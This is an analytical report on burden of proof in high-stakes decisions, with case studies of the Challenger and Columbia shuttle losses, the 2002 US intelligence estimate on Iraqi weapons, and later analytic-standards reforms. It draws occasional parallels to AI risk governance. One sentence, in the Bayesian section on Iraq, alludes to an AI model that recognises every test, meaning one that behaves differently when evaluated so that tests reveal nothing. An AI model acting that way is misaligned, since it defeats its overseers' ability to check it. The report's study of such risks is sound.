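The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate, and points out that hardly anyone understood the most important inventions when they first appeared. His principle is in effect a proof-of-harm rule. Under it, anyone who proposes a restriction should assess the risks using the available science instead of popular fears, count the losses the restriction would cause, including the opportunities it closes off, and keep it proportionate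 to the likelihood and size of the harm.

More and Steel both ask for proportionate measures, so they may agree about a well-understood danger, but they disagree when little is known. MGA is again the hard case, because a government that had to prove harm would have needed studies that the exporters kept confidential. A proactionary rule would work better if it came with a duty to disclose such studies.

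More would also treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones. For beef, this means comparing the hormones that farmers add with those naturally present in meat and other foods, which makes the added risk look trivial. The WTO Appellate Body recalled in 2008 that it had rejected this comparison ten years earlier. It had reasoned that a government would have to intervene massively in nature and in people's ordinary lives to regulate natural hormones in food, so tolerating them does not oblige it to tolerate added ones. That is a good argument about what governments can practically do, but it does not show that an added hormone is more dangerous than the same amount of a natural one. Whoever has to prove that the difference matters starts at a disadvantage.

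## The Challenger launch decision

NASA had a settled practice for approving space shuttle launches. Each contractor certified in writing that its hardware was ready to fly, and reviewers looked for faults in the evidence. This was a proof-of-safety rule, but some engineers left a teleconference on the evening of 27 January 1986 believing that NASA's managers had reversed it. The shuttle Challenger took off the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

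President Reagan appointed a commission under former Secretary of State William Rogers to find the cause. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the disaster to hot gas that leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. Each joint flexed open when the motor ignited, so the first O-ring had to close the gap within a fraction of a second. The designers intended the second as a backup, but by the end of 1982 NASA had officially stopped relying on it.

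### What the engineers knew about cold

Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, learned on the afternoon of 27 January that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings, had never been colder than 53°F (12°C) on an earlier flight. The engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

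Their evidence pointed both ways:

| Evidence | O-ring temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of January 1985 | 53°F | Hot gas got past the first O-ring in two joints and left jet-black soot |
| Flight of October 1985 | 75°F | Hot gas got past again, but left less soot, light grey in colour |
| Bench test of how quickly an O-ring springs back | 100°F | It never lost contact with the metal |
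| The same test | 75°F | It lost contact for 2.4 seconds |
| The same test | 50°F | It had not regained contact after ten minutes |
| Four test motors fired on the ground | 47–50°F | The O-rings held |
| Two tests with cold gas, not in a real joint | 30°F | The O-ring worked |

Boisjoly thought the darker, more extensive soot on the colder flight showed that cold made the leak worse. Someone on the call pointed out that there had been a leak at 75°F too. With only two flights to compare, neither side could refute the other. NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he didn't have the data to do so.

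### How Thiokol reversed its recommendation

The main call began at about 8:45 pm. Thirty-four people joined from Thiokol's plant in Utah, Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

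George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over its objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints. Thiokol was now proposing one on the eve of a launch, and the limit might ground the shuttle until April.

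Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private with his colleagues, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again until they felt that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said a management decision was necessary and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not, although NASA had stopped counting on that backup in 1982.

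When the call resumed, Thiokol's managers said that cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. Thiokol now treated that uncertainty as permission to launch, though it had treated the same uncertainty as a reason to wait two hours earlier.

### Whether the burden really moved

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that a colleague had summed up the meeting best by saying it was up to the engineers "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He called this the exact opposite of a normal review. Lund similarly testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening it had tried to show that the motor would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them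 did not.

Other participants disagreed. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young, 2002) reports that Brian Russell of Thiokol thought the call was very much like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Mulloy denied directing Thiokol to reconsider.

Robison and colleagues nevertheless argue that the burden of proof shifted, since NASA was about to fire the boosters below the 40°F limit of their certification. They think managers could have considered the shuttle ready only by presuming it would fly safely unless someone showed otherwise. Boisjoly was not a neutral co-author, but the point about certification is good, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, made it that night. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel,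 which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold, whatever happened to the seals.

The Rogers Commission found that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe", but this finding was about a different hazard, the ice that had formed on the launch tower overnight, and a different company, Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight, because it could not predict where the ice would go. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as an objection to launching, and the launch went ahead after a final inspection of the ice. "Cannot rule out" findings like Rockwell's have since led AI companies to add safeguards before a release. The ice turned out not to have caused the accident.

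The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position on the seals at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. A commercial motive is compatible with a reversed burden of proof, since a company that wants to please its customer can do so more easily when the evidence against launching is inconclusive.

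### The flights missing from the comparison

That night's discussion of past damage covered only the seven flights with O-ring heat damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

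In *Challenger*, a teaching note on the case, Cherry writes that even the incomplete plot might have suggested that cold was dangerous if the warmest flight with O-ring damage had had only one damaged O-ring instead of two.

The engineers may not have been able to draw the full plot. Robison and colleagues say the engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and other data, but he had received none of it by the time he and his colleagues had to make their case four months later.

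### How likely was a disaster at 31°F?

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) asked what could have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe. They used records from 23 earlier flights. Each flight had six primary O-rings in the joints of the type that failed, which makes 138 O-rings, nine of them damaged. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. If p is the probability of damage to one O-ring and T is the temperature in °F, the fitted curve is

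ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T.

At 60°F this gives each O-ring a 14% chance of damage. At 31°F, the estimated joint temperature at launch, it gives 82%, which implies damage to about five of the six.

O-ring damage can destroy a shuttle only if gas gets past the first O-ring and the second also fails. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the probability of these further steps and put the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

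The calculation's main weakness is that it extends a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, argue that logistic regression is inherently unsuited to this and that a forecast so far outside the data also needs expert judgment. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) starts from an assumed engineering estimate of an 80% chance of trouble at 31°F and, after adding the flight records, reaches 87%, with a range of 62% to 99%. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) cites a wider range, from 33% to 100%, which allows for doubt about which statistical model is right. Both ranges are for O-ring failure, not the loss of the shuttle. They leave the size of the risk very uncertain, but neither comes near zero.

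### Would the evidence have met either burden?

A 13% risk of disaster falls between the 5% and 50% thresholds used earlier for an AI system. Nobody could have met a requirement to show that disaster was more likely than not, or to show with 95% assurance that the launch was safe. The 13% is a minimum, so the true risk could have been above 50%, but nobody could have demonstrated that. The engineers had less to work with that night than the statisticians had later, so they were even further from proving danger. The managers could not have proved safety either, since nobody had tested a complete joint near 26°F, so the outcome was decided by which side had the burden of proof.

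Weighing the harm of a delay against the risk of launching would not have required proof. By the 1989 estimates, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk of losing the crew and the shuttle by about 11 percentage points. Waiting was worthwhile if that loss was more than about nine times as bad as the delay, and hardly anyone would deny that it was.

The same reasoning raises doubts about launching at 60°F. A 2% risk would satisfy a rule that requires 95% assurance, yet it means losing a shuttle every 50 flights on average. Robison and colleagues say the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed. But NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying during the redesign, because waiting for it would have meant a delay of about two years. The engineers felt unable to reopen that question, so they proposed a minimum of 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience.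 This compromise made their case look arbitrary, because the joint had also leaked on a warm day.

### Years of accepted damage

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that engineers and managers had together accepted one anomaly after another over several years. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and treated it as the baseline for the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the view that managers had knowingly broken rules and risked lives to keep to a schedule.

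The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA and Thiokol kept raising the amount of erosion they considered acceptable after it first appeared in 1981. On a flight in April 1985, an O-ring in another joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, although the analysis had predicted a maximum of 0.090. Marshall responded with a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival seems to show that the next shot is safer. Twenty-four flights without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disaster rate of up to 12% per flight.

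Vaughan's explanation mostly completes the one about the burden of proof by showing how launching became the default. By January 1986, "safe to fly" was an established finding that Thiokol had signed many times. Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights assumed that anyone who wanted to overturn that finding had to supply the evidence, and under that burden of proof, inconclusive evidence was not enough.

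The two explanations suggest different remedies. If managers switched rules that evening, a reminder of the usual rule might have been enough. If they sincerely believed that earlier reviews had proved the joint safe, a reminder would have achieved little, because they would have thought they were following the usual rule. They would instead have needed to treat the first unexpected damage, in 1981, as a reason to re-examine the proof that the joint was safe.

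### An objection that stopped halfway

Near the end of the call, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Thiokol then sent NASA its reasons in a fax signed by Kilminster. In it, the company conceded that colder O-rings would take longer to seal, but did not mention that its own engineers still opposed the launch.

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, at about 11:30 pm. They discussed the weather facing the booster recovery ships, and neither mentioned the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that the O-ring issue belonged to his own level of management, which had resolved it. Aldrich testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objection, as did the launch director, the head of Kennedy Space Center and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight. The launch director said he would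 not have launched if he had known.

The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have approved the flight had they known all the facts. Even one sentence in the fax saying that the engineers opposed the launch could therefore have changed the outcome, though it would have proved nothing about the seals.

### Columbia and the right to dissent

NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch on 16 January and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

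The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that NASA had again inverted the burden of proof. Engineers had to show that the foam had endangered the shuttle, but they lacked the images that might have done so. The board drew on Vaughan's work. Foam had a history much like that of the O-rings, having come loose on more than 80% of the missions for which NASA had pictures. In a later test, investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

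NASA now has a formal dissent procedure, set out in its *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements*. A team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or file a dissent. It works as follows:

1. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. In an urgent case they can present this orally and write it up afterwards.
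2. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified.
3. The managers' decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's records.
4. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal, if necessary all the way to the head of NASA.

Under these rules, a dissent from Mulloy's decision in 1986 would have gone to Reinartz, with notice to Aldrich, one of the officials who never heard about the O-rings. But somebody would have had to file it, and Boisjoly might have chosen not to. He testified that managers had a right to overrule their engineers and that he had done all he could. In 2003 Rodney Rocha, an engineer who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, wrote an email strongly criticising the refusal to get them but never sent it. The procedure also does not assign the burden of proof, so a manager who receives a dissent can still ask the dissenter to prove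 the danger.

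## The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because nobody could prove otherwise. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The report was a false alarm, unlike the Challenger decision, which missed a real danger because nobody could prove that the launch was unsafe. Three agencies had disagreed in writing with parts of the report, so the case also shows what happened to recorded dissent when the findings were made public.

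### How the agencies agree on a text

The agencies had set out their conclusions in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of written judgment on a security question. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the usual procedure. The executive branch, Congress or a military commander requests an estimate. A National Intelligence Officer, a senior specialist who works for all the agencies, defines the questions and oversees a draft. Representatives of each agency then meet to argue over the wording, and a representative who can't persuade the others may write a dissenting footnote. Outside experts read the draft, and a board of agency heads approves it.

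Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates process from 1952 to 1967, wrote that an estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed both the CIA and the wider group of agencies. The agency heads could try to persuade him but could not outvote him. Consensus on an estimate therefore means that the director accepts the text and every agency either supports it or records its dissent in a footnote. The UK Government's rules for the first International AI Safety Reports were much the same, with the chair in the director's role.

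One difference is that only agencies can dissent from an estimate. President Bush appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to explain the error. The Iraq *Case Study* in its 2005 report describes two analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center who thought Iraq had 10 to 100 tonnes of chemical agents, while the estimate gave a figure of up to 500. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which represented the centre, thought the text was already cautious enough, so no footnote recorded the analysts' view. The two analysts believed the officer in charge had deliberately left it out. The commission rejected this because the centre had passed up several chances to object.

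An estimate usually takes three to six months. Senators asked for this one in September 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise a war, and the agencies finished it in under three weeks. They held one all-day meeting and did not have outside readers review the draft. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a senior official said that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. An analyst at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed with the judgment on drones but did not join the Air Force's dissenting footnote, and gave the rush as the reason.

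### The judgments and the dissents

In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". They assessed that it was making mustard gas and nerve agents again, and that most parts of its biological programme, which included mobile factories, were larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. Most of the agencies believed, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, contradicted nearly all of this. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

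The nuclear judgment relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. These could serve as rotors in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, or as the bodies of artillery rockets. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. INR agreed, citing the very large number of tubes, how Iraq had tested them and how little it had done to hide the purchases.

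INR also rejected the wider conclusion. It wrote that Iraq might have a nuclear programme, but that the evidence was inadequate to support that judgment. It declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon because it could not see the work happening. The dissent was largely about the burden of proof, since INR wanted evidence that the programme existed before reporting that it did.

Three days after approving the estimate, the agencies published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The dissents fared badly in it:

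| Dissenter | Judgment in dispute | Place in the secret estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| INR | Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme | Two paragraphs at the end of the key judgments | "Most analysts" think so |
| Energy Department | The tubes are for centrifuges | A parenthesis inside the judgment | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Air Force | Iraq's drones are probably meant for biological attacks | A footnote beside the judgment | "Most analysts" think so |

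The public paper did not name any of the dissenting agencies. Readers could not tell that the Energy Department disagreed with the majority about centrifuges and the Air Force about drones, though each was the leading authority on its subject. Council officials told the Senate committee that they never revealed disputes between agencies in public papers, in case the country concerned picked up a believable cover story. If Iraq learned that American experts thought the tubes suited rockets, it could say the same. This policy protected the majority's view on the assumption that it was right, but Iraq did say the tubes were for rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that this was the best explanation.

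The public paper also stated its conclusions more firmly. It dropped "we judge that" and "we assess that" from the main judgments, which presented opinions as facts. The officer responsible said this was a matter of style, since the paper might appear without a named author and readers wouldn't know who "we" were. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that a similar paper from 1998 had kept its hedges while rarely using "we". The 2002 paper also omitted an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, and added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland.

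Some of the doubts were hard to find even in the secret version. The agencies wrote on page 24 that Iraq was vigorously trying to buy uranium ore. INR's view that the claims about African uranium were "highly dubious" appeared on page 84, in an annex. The agencies admitted on page 13 that they knew less about the nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, but by then they had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding it. The CIA released the key judgments, with the dissents, in July 2003, four months after the invasion, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

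### Three agencies out of four, for different reasons

The phrase "most agencies" concealed a further problem. It included the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that handles satellite pictures, neither of which analyses evidence of every kind. Only four agencies in the nuclear dispute did that:

| Agency | Are the tubes for centrifuges? | Is the other evidence enough without the tubes? | Is Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
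|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | No |
| Total in favour | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Three of the four votes supported the conclusion, although neither argument for it had a majority. The Silberman-Robb commission noted that the CIA and the Energy Department gave fundamentally conflicting reasons, and thought that stating each agency's view plainly would have exposed this. Grading each step of the argument separately, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, would have revealed the same fault.

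The Energy Department's support was also weaker than it appeared. One of its analysts told the commission that nobody had pressed the department to agree, but that it "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. If the department had denied it, the four votes would have split evenly.

### The finding that the burden had moved

The Silberman-Robb commission considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes and failed to account for old stockpiles. But it criticised them for treating that hypothesis as a presumption. They had "shifted the burden of proof" and wanted evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. In this report's terms, they followed a proof-of-safety rule, with Iraq in the position of the developer.

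They also set a standard that nothing could realistically meet. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they could have cleared Iraq only with specific information from a well-placed, reliable human source. The Senate committee had found that the agencies had no human source in Iraq reporting on these weapons after 1998.

US policy also put the burden on Iraq to prove it had disarmed. The commission thought intelligence analysts should not have copied this rule. A government can reasonably treat an unaccounted-for stockpile as a threat, but an analyst asked how likely the stockpile is to exist can't answer by pointing out that Iraq hasn't proved otherwise.

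The Senate committee had reached a similar finding a year earlier, though it wrote of a "collective presumption" and of groupthink, the tendency of a group's members to adopt what they take to be its shared view. It gives detailed evidence:

- The agencies' instructions to people gathering intelligence assumed that Iraq had the weapons and asked where they were.
- Analysts tended to treat informants who denied that the programmes existed as liars or as people who didn't know.
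- United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited an institute that the estimate had called a biological weapons plant. They found no sign of such work, and analysts put this down to the inspectors' inexperience.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency found that the evidence in Iraq fully supported the rocket explanation for the tubes. The CIA suggested that Iraq had fooled it.

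The two inquiries aren't fully independent, because the commission drew on the committee's work. The Arms Control Association noted that the commission's review of the evidence largely repeated the committee's. But the commission also interviewed analysts itself, and their remark about the well-placed source is the most direct evidence that the burden of proof had shifted.

The Senate committee puts more weight on a separate error, which was presenting a suspicion as knowledge. The burden of proof explains why the agencies leaned towards suspicion, but it doesn't explain this error. Under a proof-of-safety rule, an analyst may report that nobody has shown that Iraq disarmed. The agencies went further and wrote that Iraq *has* the weapons, which is like reporting a "cannot rule out" finding as a discovery. Two CIA analysts told the committee's staff that the sentence should have begun with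 "we judge" or "we assess".

The presumption that Iraq had weapons also doesn't explain every mistake. Nearly all the information about mobile biological factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who fabricated it. An analyst who demanded positive proof of a weapons programme might still have accepted his account. The army's rocket specialists advised that the tubes were too precisely made for rockets, without knowing what precision Iraq's own rockets required. Satellites photographed suspect sites more than twice as often in 2002 as in 2001, and analysts who didn't know this mistook the additional pictures of activity for an increase in activity. The commission argued that the presumption made people less careful with such evidence, which is plausible, but better checking would have helped under either burden of proof.

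The nuclear dispute supports the commission's finding most clearly. INR had the same evidence as the CIA, asked for proof that a programme existed and came closer to the truth. But INR was not generally sceptical, since it filed no dissent on chemical or biological weapons, where the majority was just as wrong.

### Whether past deception justified the presumption

Defenders of the agencies asked how anyone could have cleared Saddam Hussein, given his record. An earlier mistake by the agencies gave them good reason to ask. In November 1990 the agencies had followed a proof-of-harm rule and judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered a large one.

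Dawn's *How proof became a burden* also cites the 1995 defection of Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who revealed programmes that inspectors had missed and named the man who ran Iraq's deception operations. The article argues that being fooled twice led the agencies to shift the burden of proof. But Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed its usable stocks on his orders. The agencies took his testimony about deception more seriously than his testimony about destruction.

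A history of deception can justify a high starting probability. It can also justify giving little weight to a search that finds nothing. Suppose analysts were 80% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, and that a search would miss them 70% of the time. After one search that found nothing, the probability should have been

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 74%.

Ten independent searches that found nothing should have lowered the probability that Iraq had weapons from 80% to about 10%. If Iraq's concealment was perfect, the searches provided no evidence and the probability should have stayed at 80%, as it nearly does with an AI model that recognises every test. Finding nothing could not have raised the probability, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing in a country without weapons as in one that is hiding them. Analysts were therefore wrong to treat empty sites as a sign of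 skilful deception, whatever Iraq's record of lying.

Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not it was true, so the claim was hardly evidence either way. The tubes themselves were better evidence, because they had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

Obstruction is harder to dismiss as evidence of weapons, since a country with nothing to hide would seem to have little reason to hinder inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted to look strong, so he destroyed his stocks and deliberately left others unsure whether he still had them. The commission doubted that considering this possibility would have changed the estimate, but criticised analysts for never considering it.

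Another defence was that foreign intelligence services had also believed Iraq was armed. This defence is weaker than it sounds because the services had shared reports without identifying the sources, so several could count the same informant as separate confirmation.

The commission agreed with the defenders "only in part". It thought that doubts about Iraq would have remained however good the intelligence, but that the agencies should at least have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew. That seems fair. Neither burden of proof can be right for every question about a secretive government, since one failed in 1990, when Iraq was hiding a programme, and the other failed in 2002, when it wasn't.

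### One estimate for two decisions

Analysts told the commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had. This makes sense for a general deciding whether to issue protective suits, since suits are cheap and a gas attack on unprotected soldiers would be terrible. Suppose suits are worth issuing if the probability that Iraq has chemical weapons is above 2%, while a war to remove the weapons would be worth fighting, if at all, only above 80%. At 30%, an analyst who reports that Iraq has chemical weapons gives the general good advice but misleads the president, whereas reporting the probability would have served both. Jeffrey made the same point with the vaccine that might go to children or to monkeys.

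The agencies did not explain their worst-case approach in the estimate. The CIA had been more open four months earlier, in a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Its counterterrorism staff wrote in an opening note that their approach was "purposefully aggressive in seeking to draw connections", because any link could be very dangerous. Readers of the note knew that the staff were trying to avoid missing a link, and could discount the paper's conclusions accordingly.

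### Directive 203 and the ombudsman

In December 2004, Congress passed an intelligence reform law that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies and made it responsible for the quality of their analysis. The resulting standards date from 2007 and were revised in 2015 and 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. They are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Several of its nine rules of good practice directly address faults in the 2002 estimate.

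Analysts must separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable something is, and the directive defines "likely" as 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95%, and "unlikely" as 20–45%. Confidence is how good the evidence for that judgment is. An analyst could have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a rumour from one unknown informant is likely to be true. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. The directive partly answers Rudner's objection that a probability also needs supporting evidence, because analysts now have to report how strong that evidence is.

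Other rules require analysts to distinguish information from assumptions, to say what follows if a crucial assumption is wrong, and to name signs that would change their judgment. The last rule would have been difficult to reconcile with how the CIA defended its view that the tubes were for centrifuges. The commission called this view a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because analysts treated facts on both sides as support for it. If they had had to say beforehand what would count against it, an exact match with Iraq's declared rockets would have been an obvious candidate.

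The directive does not assign the burden of proof or specify how probable a danger must be before analysts report it. It should make a presumption visible, which might be enough when the reader is alert. It also instructs analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, so they cannot comply by being vague.

The directive also requires agencies to practise alternative analysis, which means testing a conclusion by developing rival explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. The commission wanted to go further and set up groups "licensed to be troublesome", which would have to be able to argue that a threat was smaller than believed as well as larger. The commission noted that Team B, a famous exercise of the 1970s, had only taken a harder line.

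New procedures might not have been enough. The agencies already had formal ways of challenging a shared assumption in 2002, but the Senate committee found that nobody had used them to question whether Iraq had active programmes. The CIA asked outside contractors to look at the tubes, but gave them only its own information and one day to do the work. Psychologists have also tested whether an appointed critic changes minds as well as a sincere one, but the answer is disputed.

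The third reform is an ombudsman at ODNI who hears analysts' complaints about bias, political pressure or poor analysis. Analysts normally have to try their own agency's procedures first, unless they fear those procedures won't keep their names secret. The ombudsman holds no other position at ODNI and can counsel analysts, arbitrate or open an inquiry.

The CIA had its own ombudsman from 1992, and his record gives some idea of what the role can do. In June 2002 he received a confidential complaint that the paper on al-Qaeda did not make clear that the CIA's Middle East analysts had never agreed to it. An ombudsman can deal with that kind of problem, but the weapons estimate was harder because there was little to complain about. Neither inquiry found that politicians had made analysts change a judgment, and the analysts said they sincerely believed what they wrote. In a 2004 survey, 17% of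 analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% of all CIA analysts.

### The Dissent Channel

INR's alternative view is easy to confuse with a message sent through the Dissent Channel, because INR is part of the State Department, which runs the channel. INR's view was that the evidence did not show a revived nuclear programme. The Dissent Channel carries objections to policy, not to intelligence findings, so a diplomat who accepted the entire estimate could still have used it to argue against invading.

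The State Department created the channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, under William Rogers, who later led the Challenger inquiry. Employees can use it alone or in groups. Their messages go to the department's senior leaders, who are supposed to send a substantive reply. The rules forbid reprisals. The messages are not meant for the public, though some have leaked.

Dissents don't always separate fact from policy. In July 2021, about two dozen diplomats in Kabul used the dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and to recommend a faster evacuation. An AI panel that reports on risks without recommending policies, as the UN panel does, would need something like INR's procedure for its members' disagreements. A company that has to decide on a release might need both that procedure and a dissent channel.

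### Counting agencies on the origin of COVID-19

When President Biden asked the agencies in 2021 how the COVID-19 pandemic had begun, they did not produce a majority text with footnotes. They published a count for each explanation, with a level of confidence. Some have since changed their minds:

| Date | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Laboratory-related incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
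| August 2021 | 5, low confidence | 1 (FBI, moderate confidence) | 3 |
| June 2023 | 5, low confidence | 2 (FBI, moderate; Energy Department, low) | 2 |
| January 2025 | 5, low confidence | 3 (FBI, moderate; Energy Department and CIA, low) | 1 |

The five include the National Intelligence Council, the joint body that produces estimates. The last row assumes that no other agency changed its assessment when the CIA did. All the agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

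Counting the agencies that hold each view, as the COVID-19 assessments did, has advantages over recording dissent in a footnote. The 2002 estimate presented one view as its conclusion and the others as exceptions, so a summary could omit the exceptions and still look complete. The COVID-19 assessments treated neither explanation as the default, so an agency that thought the evidence insufficient could say so without seeming to support either side. In 2002, an undecided agency had to go along with the majority or write a dissent, as INR did. The count also shows readers how opinion is changing and how tentative most of it is.

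But the count leaves out the agencies' reasons. The 2023 summary stated that the Energy Department and the FBI favoured a laboratory incident for different reasons, without giving them. Those reasons could differ as much as the CIA's and the Energy Department's did on Iraq. The count also gives every agency the same weight, regardless of how much it knows about virology, and treats each as unanimous. In 2021, analysts at the three undecided agencies were divided, with some favouring each explanation and others rating them equally likely.

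A count of agencies' positions also hides their probabilities, so the majority position can differ from the one the average estimate supports. Suppose the five agencies that favour a natural origin each put the chance of a laboratory incident at 45%, the three that favour a laboratory incident each put it at 80%, and the undecided one puts it at 50%. These invented figures fit the published count, in which most agencies favour a natural origin, but the average estimate is a 57% chance of a laboratory incident.

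The published confidence levels don't fill this gap, because they concern the quality of the evidence. They may even mislead, since a hurried reader could easily take "low confidence" to mean that the agency thinks its own conclusion is improbable. The 2021 summary and the CIA's 2025 statement each combine a low confidence level with a claim about which origin was more likely in a single sentence, which Directive 203 seems to forbid.

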